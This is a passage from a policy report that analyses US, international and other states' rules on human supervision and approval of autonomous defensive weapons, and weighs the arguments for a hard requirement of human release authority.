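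### What must the supervisor be able to do?

The exemptions for lethal defensive weapons with an autonomous mode depend on supervision. By definition, this requires that operators be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has failed. A stop button that relies on the same software as the malfunctioning weapon may not be enough. The controls must also show clearly what the system is doing and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

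The directive sets no minimum time for a veto. Some damage may be acceptable, so the last moment at which an operator can usefully intervene depends on what the weapon fires and what it might hit. A gun that fires its first burst at a flock of birds has probably done nothing unacceptable, and an operator who stops it then has supervised it successfully. A single interceptor hitting a friendly jet would be a disaster, so the operator must be able to prevent the launch or destroy the interceptor in flight.

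The weapon in the earlier example might meet the definition if a trained supervisor can recognise a mistake within the 4-second veto window. With neither that window nor a way to recall the interceptor, it would meet the definition only if the damage from one mistaken launch were acceptable.

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles are a harder case, because the crew can prevent only later bursts. Whether this counts as supervision depends on how much harm one burst can do to nearby soldiers. Under the definition, the officials who decide whether the exemption applies make that judgment.

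The definition concerns what the design makes possible, so it also doesn't require the operator to intervene well. An operator asleep at the console has the same technical ability to stop the weapon as one who is paying attention. The directive separately requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to be trained and to take appropriate care.

Its general safety standard is also based on acceptable risk. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. This is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, where holding fire can get the crew killed. But two honest officials could reach different conclusions about the same weapon, because the definition depends on what they consider "acceptable"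 and "unacceptable".

### The waiver and the exclusions

If the military need is urgent, any of the under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the vice chairman, may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver does not remove the basic requirement for human judgment or the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

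Congress included a section on notification of these waivers in the 2026 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification can expose a waiver to political scrutiny, but it doesn't give Congress a veto.

The directive excludes some weapons, including cyberspace capabilities, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand. These are exempt from both senior review and the directive's requirement for appropriate human judgment, though other rules and the law of war still apply. The exclusion makes sense for hand-guided munitions, since a person steers them. It is odder for mines, which explode when something sets them off, with nobody in or on the loop. The exclusion also covers autonomous cyber weapons, even those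 that could cause far more damage than an automatic gun.

| Element | Status under the 2023 directive |
| --- | --- |
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment | Mandatory for every weapon covered, with no waiver procedure |
| Testing and legal review | Mandatory, with no waiver procedure |
| Senior review | Mandatory unless an exemption applies; the Deputy Secretary may waive it |
| Operator's ability to end an engagement in time | Mandatory for the exemptions for lethal autonomous defences; other autonomous weapons may lack it if they pass senior review |
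| Use of an exempt weapon outside its exemption | Commanders need specific approval |
| Switching an approved weapon to automatic fire | Discretionary, within its approved use and the rules of engagement |
| Human approval of each target | Discretionary; commanders may order it |

The directive is mandatory for people who work under it. A Deputy Secretary signed the 2023 text, and the department's leaders can replace it without an act of Congress.

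### Why do officials keep saying that a human is required?

General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, held a similar view to Colonel Pelini, the counter-drone official who thought that policy required a human to authorise each engagement. CSIS cites Murray as saying in April 2021 that a lethal effect against another human required a human in the decision-making process, which he thought was well within current policy. The news outlet that reported his remarks called the requirement official policy, but CSIS says it is not.

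Murray may have been expressing a personal limit that a commander is free to adopt. He was also talking about attacks on people, whereas Pelini was responsible for defences against drones. Pelini's mistake matters more for air defence, because a developer who shares it may leave out an automatic mode that the policy allows.

The 2023 rewrite was partly an attempt to clear this up. When it was released, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system. Two years later, he was still correcting the same mistake. He partly blames the word "loop", which can refer to a commander's decision to use force on a mission or to an operator's decision about a single shot. An official who promises a human in the loop may mean only that a commander will authorise the mission. Horowitz would drop the phrase and talk about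 human judgment and responsibility instead.

He is an excellent source on what the drafters intended. His remedy is less convincing, because "human judgment" has the same ambiguity. The phrase covers both a commander who approved a mission hours earlier and an operator who approves a shot now. The loop terms, if people define them properly, at least distinguish these two cases.

### The overdue update

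On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

The Pentagon had not released a revised version by late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and no replacement appeared to have been published by early December. The January 2023 text therefore still appears to be in force. The memorandum explicitly rescinded an earlier presidential memorandum on AI but not the directive, so missing the deadline would not by itself create a gap in policy.

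It is hard to predict whether the new version will loosen the rules. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, and the senior review could be treated as one of them. An earlier Pentagon order on terms for AI suppliers implied that the department would reassess existing restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

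But the memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This resembles supervision with a veto much more than approval of each shot. The current directive meets this requirement without putting a human in the loop, and a revised one could too.

The department has meanwhile shortened other approvals. Under a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, reviewers must finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged, so weapons may reach bases sooner without any change in who may fire them.

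### What could Congress change?

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation act would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Lawmakers were worried about AI that generates lists of targets or plans of attack. The current definitions largely miss this problem, because a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a target from a computer-generated list. Extending the directive to the software that produces the list would make it harder to treat the operator's selection as the whole decision.

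A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July. The Senate committee's version of the authorisation act would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget and authority to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon is pursuing a similar command and wants it running by October 2027. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that it was doubtful the final act would include the Senate's proposed command. A command could change who develops and operates these weapons, but creating one would not by itself require a human to approve each shot.

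Senator Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would come closer to a hard constraint than the directive does. The bill would ban weapons from selecting new targets after a loss of communications, a rule with no direct equivalent in the directive. The directive's nearest rule requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to stop or obtain further input from an operator.

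This would matter most for weapons without a crew. Horowitz considers autonomous weapons increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A destroyer that lost contact with headquarters would still have a crew to supervise its guns. A robotic boat that lost its link would have to hold fire against an incoming missile unless an operator had already selected that missile, even though the current directive doesn't require the senior review for supervised self-defence of such a boat.

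## What do international law and other states require?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a supervised missile defence comes under the same international humanitarian law (also called the law of armed conflict) as a rifle or a bomber. Three of its duties bear on the decision to fire. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises, parties to a conflict must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

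### Applying the duties to a defensive shot

The duties apply even when a crew fires only to protect itself. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets them out most fully, defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but most lawyers regard the three basic duties as binding on every state.

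The principle of distinction allows a ship to fire at an incoming missile but forbids it from targeting an airliner. It does not protect a friendly jet with a broken transponder, because it exists to protect civilians. A navy's obligation to avoid killing its own pilots comes mostly from its own orders.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Wreckage from an intercepted missile rarely endangers anyone if it falls into the sea, but it might if it falls on a town. Somebody has to weigh that risk against the harm the missile would do if it got through.

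The Protocol's rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, which in effect obliges a supervisor with a working stop button to use it in that situation.

### Must a person approve each shot?

The case for human approval starts from the principle that the law places obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", as stated in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). A radar computer that compares a track's speed with a threshold therefore can't owe a legal duty or be held responsible for breaching one. According to Anews, the UN human rights office also doubts that machines can make the complex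 assessments the law requires. Many lawyers conclude that a human must make the legal judgement behind every attack.

This seems right, but it doesn't specify when the human makes the judgement or how many shots it may cover. A captain who approves conditions for automatic fire also makes a legal judgement, but does so earlier and about a class of objects.

On the opposing reading, the law limits what forces may hit and how much harm they may cause, but lets them choose the method. On this view, if an automatic gun destroys only missiles and harms no civilians, nobody has broken the law by letting it fire without human approval. Russia takes roughly this position. Its delegate calls human control an important element in complying with the law, but says that states should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting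 Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026.

The law contains no general rule of one approval per shot, as the opposing reading says, but that reading understates the duty of precaution, which governs conduct as well as results. A crew that fires at an unchecked track and happens to hit a missile may still have failed to do everything feasible.

Whether a human check is feasible depends mostly on time. Suppose a slow drone is three minutes from a base beside a civilian airport, and the crew has a camera that could show what it is. A commander who lets the launcher fire within a second would struggle to argue that no further check was feasible. If a rocket is fired at an armoured vehicle from a hundred metres away, the only feasible human check is before the crew arms the system. The same duty can therefore require a person in the loop for the drone but not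 for the rocket.

An early judgement can also go out of date. If the commander approves automatic fire over an empty market at dawn, the expected harm from falling wreckage will be much higher by noon, once the market is busy. The law sets no expiry time for the approval, but somebody has to revisit it.

### The ICRC's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop the law of war, wants a new treaty to address this problem partly by limiting what autonomous weapons may target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict them to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, location or intended purpose. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries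 soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A person who approved the bus as a target while it carried soldiers would have been right at the time, but the weapon would still hit a civilian object. A missile doesn't pose this risk because it has no civilian use to return to.

A second proposal would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

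Defences against missiles pass both tests comfortably. Defences against drones and boats are harder to place, and the working paper does not discuss them. Read literally, its proposals would produce these results:

| Target | Why it is a lawful target | Automatic fire under the ICRC's proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incoming missile or rocket | By nature | Allowed, within the other limits |
| Purpose-built military attack drone | By nature | Allowed, within the other limits |
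| Shop-bought quadcopter carrying a grenade | By use | Barred |
| Civilian speedboat packed with explosives | By use | Barred |
| Enemy soldier at the fence | A person taking part in the fighting | Barred |

The result for speedboats matches the U.S. Navy's description of Phalanx, which keeps a person in the loop against small boats. The result for quadcopters is more awkward, because they are among the most likely things to attack a base in large numbers, but the same model may belong to a journalist or a farmer. Negotiators would have to decide whether carrying a grenade makes a quadcopter a military object by nature, and whether a sensor could detect the grenade.

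The target rule also does little to prevent misidentification. An automatic gun set to fire only at missiles can still hit an aircraft that its computer has classified as a missile. Supervision and limits on time and place matter more for this risk. The ICRC urged states to keep the detailed measures on human judgement and control in the July 2026 draft of the experts' report. The equivalent measures in the December 2025 version cover the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, the number of engagements the weapon may carry out by itself, and timely deactivation.

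A missile-defence crew would probably find the limit on the number of engagements the least familiar. A battery might fire automatically at ten missiles and then wait for a person to renew its permission. This would contain the damage from a faulty classifier, but in a saturation attack it could stop the battery before it fires at the eleventh missile. The December draft specifies no number, so a state could avoid this problem by setting a high limit, which would then do little to contain the damage from a faulty classifier.

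### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The experts meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the treaty's member states asked the experts to agree on elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026).

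The December 2025 draft describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology that can carry out every step from identifying a target to engaging it "without intervention by a human operator". It adds that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the use and effects of such weapons to comply with the law. The draft does not define this phrase or use the better-known "meaningful human control".

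These two provisions make little sense together if control means approving every target. A weapon that needs a person's approval to fire does not engage without human intervention, so the draft would have no LAWS to regulate. The control it calls for must therefore include other forms, such as supervision or limits a person sets beforehand.

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had raised this possibility. According to Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

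The draft doesn't strictly require a person on the loop either. It recommends that states ensure a LAWS can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. An interceptor that self-destructs automatically could satisfy this even if no supervisor could recall it.

Successive drafts also treated human control differently. A November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the draft described such control as "needed" and said that states "should" ensure it through the measures it listed. The chair had also moved the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement" from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to LAWS, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW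 Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes. This makes it harder to cite the draft as proof that current law contains a separate duty of human control.

### The text agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report's definition of autonomous weapons matters a good deal for missile defence. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the talks, says it excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and the timing, which is close to the meaning of "in the loop" used here.

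On the last day, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said he understood the definition to depend on what a system can do. Its purpose and primary function are irrelevant on this reading, and the group had considered proposals based on them without adopting any. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude an automatic gun from the definition by arguing that it exists to stop missiles.

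The chair also explained that a group of targets is specific only if the people responsible for the attack determined it themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they only give the system a category and it picks the objects, the system remains a LAWS. Aegis in Auto-Special, which fires at any track that fits the captain's description, would therefore count as one. The chair's distinction is very close to the Pentagon's distinction between a specific target group and a general class. The status of a Phalanx gun in manual mode is less clear, because the gun can fire by itself but a person chooses the target and when to fire.

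A weapon is not unlawful just because it counts as a LAWS. 日本時事新聞 lists the measures in the adopted report: a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on the scale of the operation, target types, duration and area, and, as far as possible, an ability to stop or disable the weapon. States should also counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An Aegis crew with tight conditions, a key and an abort button could plausibly meet all these measures.

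Negotiators removed several stricter provisions before the final version. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from 3 September, the chair says he deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria's delegate said the paragraph had covered manufacturing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that negotiators also removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

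Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in pointing out what is missing, but the transcript supports its general account. The loss of predictability and reliability is probably the most serious for automated defence, because a captain would want to know about both before letting a machine-learning classifier decide which tracks are drones.

### Türkiye's reading

Shortly before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record how the country understood it. The delegate said that references to control and human judgement created no standards beyond existing law and "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also read one of the measures as allowing autonomous functions, including for self-protection, within limits that a human had authorised earlier.

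This describes on-the-loop defence almost exactly. The chair agreed to record the statement, and no other delegation responded before he suspended the session. Their silence doesn't show that they agreed, particularly at the end of a long week when they still had a report to finish. Austria told the preparatory meeting a few days later that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons.

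Still, Türkiye's reading fits the structure of the text better than a requirement for "constant direct control" would. That requirement would also demand much more than supervision with a veto. Austria could accept that a supervisor need not directly control every phase of an engagement and still insist that the supervisor be able to stop it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. It endorsed the September elements and told the experts to draw up an instrument by 2028. It left the instrument's legal force open, and the experts will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year and must again decide by consensus.

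The conference settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Delegations had already disagreed widely over what the talks were for. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029, while Austria, Brazil and five other states wanted a draft protocol in 2027.

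A large majority of states supports negotiations. In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for them by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The Assembly had already reaffirmed in resolution 80/57, from its 2025 session, that forces must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances, a description that might fit a good rocket defence. Such resolutions are political recommendations and do not oblige a battery commander to change a firing mode.

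Even a successful protocol would bind only the states that joined it. The convention has 128 parties, but only 111 had joined its protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, a treaty would not bind three countries that have a great deal of automatic missile defence.

### What other governments have said

Of the states compared here, Russia states its position most clearly. Its delegate told the September meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons using AI and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also claimed that LAWS could significantly reduce harm. Russia's policy leaves the form of human control to each state, so it permits a supervisor with a veto and perhaps much weaker control.

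The United Kingdom was more procedural in its statements at the same meeting and during the talks. It welcomed the agreed report, wanted future work to stay under the convention and stressed that the text should be legally and operationally sound. These statements do not commit British forces to approving each target. China said even less. It supported continued development of rules and a mandate that everyone could accept, then abstained in the October vote.

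Israel voted against the October resolution, as did the United States, Russia, North Korea and Belarus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, also lists Israel among the military powers that opposed the push for binding rules in November. Israel's opposition to a treaty does not establish who must release an Iron Dome interceptor, and it is not evidence that human control is absent.

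In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan said it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement at all. This position still allows automatic defences. A ship's gun, for example, has human involvement if a captain sets the conditions for firing and a supervisor can stop it.

### Is on-the-loop defence against materiel forbidden?

Neither existing law nor the texts agreed in 2026 forbid automatic defensive fire. The law of war does forbid particular uses, such as automatic fire that the people responsible cannot confine to lawful targets, or firing without a check that the crew had time to make. The September elements would treat many missile defences as lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) but would let them operate within limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants much stricter rules but would still allow automatic fire at missiles.

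Automatic fire is hardest to justify legally when a defence is engaging small drones over a populated area. The drones may be ordinary civilian models, wreckage can land on people, and a slow approach may give the crew enough time to check the target. A commander could well have a legal duty in these conditions to put a person in the loop, even though no treaty uses that phrase.

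## Why make human release authority a hard constraint instead of a setting?

In most of the defences described so far, human approval is a setting. An Aegis captain can turn it off for cruise missiles, and the Pentagon's directive lets commanders decide whether to require it. A hard constraint would remove that choice. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published while the Pentagon was rewriting the directive, calls for "hardcoding human control" instead of another attempt to define autonomous weapons.

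Few detailed proposals make human release authority a hard constraint for missile defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. But operational commanders could waive the rule, so it is a setting with a cautious default. The group would also exempt time-critical defences. In the earlier example of a missile 30 seconds from impact, a five-second minimum would delay the launch to second 13, one second too late to leave time for a second shot.

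The arguments for a hard constraint are about responsibility, pressure, shared software faults, enemy deception and escalation. Most are weaker when the target is a missile, but by very different amounts.

### Responsibility needs a decider

The moral argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whenever a weapon kills somebody, a person must be answerable for it.
2. A machine cannot be answerable.
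3. A person is answerable for a shot only if they decided on that shot.
4. Therefore a person must decide on every shot, and no user should be able to switch this requirement off.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes what it means to be answerable for a decision to fire. He was leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when he authorised his men to fire on what he believed was an enemy position. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Investigators could ask him what he had known and why he gave the order.

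But he had good reasons for giving it, since his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio traffic all indicated the same thing. His case supports the claim that a human decision makes it clear who must answer for a mistake, but it is poor evidence that a human decision prevents the mistake, and Ramos doesn't claim otherwise.

The third premise is the weakest. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for where the shells land without having chosen each person they hit, and a captain who activates automatic fire can be responsible in much the same way. Blaming the captain for unforeseeable software behaviour may seem unfair, but requiring approval may not help much, because it can shift the blame to an operator who had four seconds to question a wrong label on a screen.

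If an interceptor destroys a missile over open sea, nobody dies, so the first premise does not apply. Another opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, argues from just war theory that judgements about civilian immunity and proportionate force require a human being. Defending a warship against an incoming missile rarely requires either judgement. Ramos, who thinks it would be a mistake to remove people from lethal decisions in ground combat, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. But the argument applies again if the system mistakes an airliner for a missile.

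### Pressure and precommitment

Before sailing past the Sirens, Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged to be untied. This is the standard example of precommitment, in which someone who expects their judgment to worsen gives up a choice beforehand.

In air defence, the argument is that an attack leaves people frightened, tired and short of time, which impairs their judgement. Automatic fire also relieves them of work. A commander who can switch it on will therefore be most tempted to do so when least able to judge whether it is wise. An outside authority should require human release beforehand and give the commander no setting that removes the requirement.

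Some evidence suggests that institutional pressure favours speed. The US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. ExecutiveGov reported that Hegseth's September memo on counter-drone weapons told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and required a signed explanation for any rejected request. The memo covers equipment approvals rather than decisions to fire, but an officer who must justify refusals in writing, and not approvals, will probably refuse less often.

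The difficulty with the precommitment argument is that people are under most pressure when automatic fire is most useful. A commander who switches to automatic during a saturation attack may be panicking, or may be using the mode as intended. Unlike Ulysses, who knew what the Sirens would do to him, a legislator has to commit without knowing what the next raid will look like.

A hard constraint still requires people to make judgments under pressure. It replaces one decision about the mode with a rapid series of decisions about individual tracks. If fear and fatigue make a commander unfit to choose the mode, they probably also make an operator unfit to approve ten launches in a minute. This is especially a problem with missiles, which leave little time for each decision.

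Precommitment can also favour automatic fire. Aegis officers, for example, precommit when they write their conditions for automatic fire months before a deployment. The argument for precommitment supports only deciding calmly and in advance when to switch to automatic and when to switch back. To justify a ban on switching, one would have to show that commanders would otherwise switch wrongly often enough to do more harm than the ban.

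### One fault in every battery

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computers shut down. The date line is well known, but testing had missed its effect on the software. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses the incident to show how complex systems can surprise their designers. The incident also illustrates the paper's argument about shared faults, since eight competent pilots would not all have made the same mistake at the same moment.

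Scharre reasons that identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. Thousands of people, by contrast, are extremely unlikely to misread a situation in exactly the same way. He therefore thinks militaries should consider the total damage that all weapons of a type could do before somebody corrects the fault, even if each weapon is less likely to fail than a person.

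Suppose ten batteries share a fault that labels one type of friendly aircraft as a missile, and each battery meets one such aircraft. In automatic mode, all ten fire. If an operator must approve each launch, and each operator independently has an even chance of noticing the mistake, five aircraft survive on average, and the probability that all ten operators approve is 1 in 1,024.

Human approval protects against a shared fault only to the extent that the operator has an independent source of information, such as a camera, a flight plan or a radio call from the pilot. Ten operators who took the same course and see the same false label on the same display may well all approve.

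This argument applies almost as strongly when the intended target is a missile, because the danger is that the software mistakes something else for a missile. The possible damage varies widely. According to Scharre, it depends on factors including the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition, the weapon's range and how long it takes someone to correct the failure. A short-range gun can hit only what comes close to the ship, while a long-range battery can keep firing at distant aircraft until its launchers are empty.

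Scharre wants a person involved mainly as a fail-safe who can stop the weapon after its first mistake. A supervisor with a usable veto can do that, so the risk of shared faults supports a hard rule that somebody must always be able to stop the weapon more strongly than one that somebody must approve each shot. The two rules are nearly equivalent if the weapon fires so quickly that the supervisor can stop it only after it has emptied its launchers.

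### An enemy can provoke automatic fire

Scharre describes three ways an enemy can manipulate an autonomous weapon. The enemy can hack the weapon's software, feed false data to its sensors (spoofing), or exploit its predictable responses, which he calls behavioural hacking. The last method needs no access to the computer. If a ship fires automatically at anything fast, low and closing, an enemy can learn this by probing and then send cheap decoys until the ship runs out of interceptors. The enemy might also time an attack for when friendly jets are flying home along the same path.

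An adversary may have a political reason to manipulate a weapon system. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly-fire or civilian-harm incidents. The host country might then restrict American access, bases or overflight. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, but gave no evidence that anyone was planning such an attack.

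People fall for feints too. More importantly, a ban on automatic fire makes a battery more predictable, and so easier to plan against, than one that might switch to automatic. If an enemy knows that a battery can never fire without approval, and that its crew can approve about six launches a minute, it can plan a raid of twenty missiles to overwhelm the crew.

Human approval also adds little against decoys that imitate missiles, because an operator with a few seconds usually can't tell the two apart either. A mistake there would probably waste an interceptor. Approval helps more when the enemy wants the battery to shoot down an aircraft, because the crew may know the aircraft is due.

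### Automatic exchanges can escalate

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. According to the first official report, an automated programme made a very large sale unusually fast, and high-frequency trading programmes reacted to it and to each other. Researchers have since disputed that account, but Scharre finds broad agreement that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, but he points out that no outside authority can pause a war.

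The military version of the argument assumes that rival automatic systems will react to each other faster than leaders can follow, that neither side will know the other's rules, and that nobody outside the conflict will be able to stop the systems. One accidental shot could then grow into a battle. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* also warns that troops who don't fully understand how these systems fail may inadvertently escalate a conflict by using them too early.

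For this to happen, each reaction must provoke another. An interceptor that destroys a missile usually provokes nothing, because nobody has died and the attacker's defences have nothing new to shoot at unless they mistake the interceptor for an attack. Letting the missile through could easily be more dangerous, because a government that has just lost 200 sailors will be under much heavier pressure to retaliate.

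The risk of escalation is therefore a poor reason to require human approval for shots at missiles, but a much better one when a system can fire at crewed aircraft or at the launch site. Scharre gives the example of an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis. It might attack a legitimate military target when its commanders did not want to fight, and whoever sent it would in effect have let it start the war. An air-defence battery on a tense border poses a milder version of the same problem if it can fire automatically at the other side's pilots.

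### The case for leaving it to commanders

Delay can kill the people the weapon is there to defend, and threats vary too much for one rule to balance speed and caution correctly. A crew has time to examine a slow drone, but not forty missiles at once. The commander may also know things that nobody could write into a statute, such as that the airspace is closed tonight or that a patrol with a faulty transponder is due back at four in the morning. This local knowledge can lead a commander to restrict automatic fire as well as to allow more of it.

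Other safeguards remain when nobody approves individual shots. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 study from an American research organisation, argued that common fears about autonomous weapons leave out the larger military process for using force. It judged that the feared problems pose a low real risk to civilians and friendly troops. In air defence, the larger process includes airspace control, identification procedures and rules of engagement.

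This reassurance applies best to older systems. As Americans for Responsible Innovation notes, Aegis and Patriot run on explicit if-then rules, which engineers can trace after an accident. A machine-learning model can produce wrong outputs with high confidence, and without warning the operator, when conditions differ from its training data. If the airspace controller and the battery both rely on such a model, the surrounding safeguards may fail together.

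Supporters of autonomous weapons also appeal to the arms race. The second Washington Examiner piece describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that refuses the technology gives ground to Russia and China. The case for autonomy in missile defence doesn't really depend on this argument, because the speed of the attack determines how quickly a defence must react, and a rival's missiles would be just as fast if a person had approved each one.

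### An invented comparison

Suppose a defence has two modes. In automatic mode, it fires at every track it classifies as a threat and always hits. In consent mode, an operator has to approve each shot. Consent stops half of the mistaken engagements, but the delay lets 1 percent of real threats through. In each of the following periods, the system classifies 20 friendly aircraft as threats.

| Real threats | Friendly aircraft that consent saves | Extra hits that consent allows | Better mode |
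| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 | Consent, clearly |
| 980 | 10 | 9.8 | Consent, barely |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50 | Automatic, clearly |

If *M* is the number of mistaken tracks and *R* the number of real threats, requiring consent saves 0.5 × *M* aircraft but allows 0.01 × *R* more hits. If losing a friendly aircraft is as bad as taking a hit, these balance when *R* is 50 times *M*, or 1,000 real threats for 20 mistaken tracks. If a hit on a crowded ship is ten times as bad, they balance at 5 real threats per mistaken track.

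The two percentages would also change during a battle. In a saturation attack, a hurried operator might stop only 10 percent of mistakes, and the delay might let 5 percent of threats through. With losses again weighted equally, automatic fire and human consent would break even at 2 real threats per mistaken one. Heavy attacks favour automatic fire because there are more real threats, delay lets a larger share of them through, and operators catch a smaller share of mistakes. These conditions reverse in quiet periods, which favours consent.

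The ratio of real threats to mistaken engagements can be low in practice. By Scharre's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 Iraq war hit friendly aircraft. Even if the other nine were all against real threats, the ratio was only 4.5 to 1. That is far below 50 but above 2, so the better mode would depend on how well the operators were checking.

The best mode therefore varies, which is the strongest reason to have a setting. A hard constraint can still do better if the people who control the setting use it badly enough. They might misjudge the ratio, because mistaken tracks look like threats and the crew can't count them on the screen. With the original figures, the commander would need to know whether more than about 2 percent of the apparent threats are mistaken.

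Small misjudgements matter less than this suggests. With 980 real threats, choosing the wrong mode adds a net 0.2 losses. The most harmful errors are large ones, such as treating a quiet night as a saturation attack.

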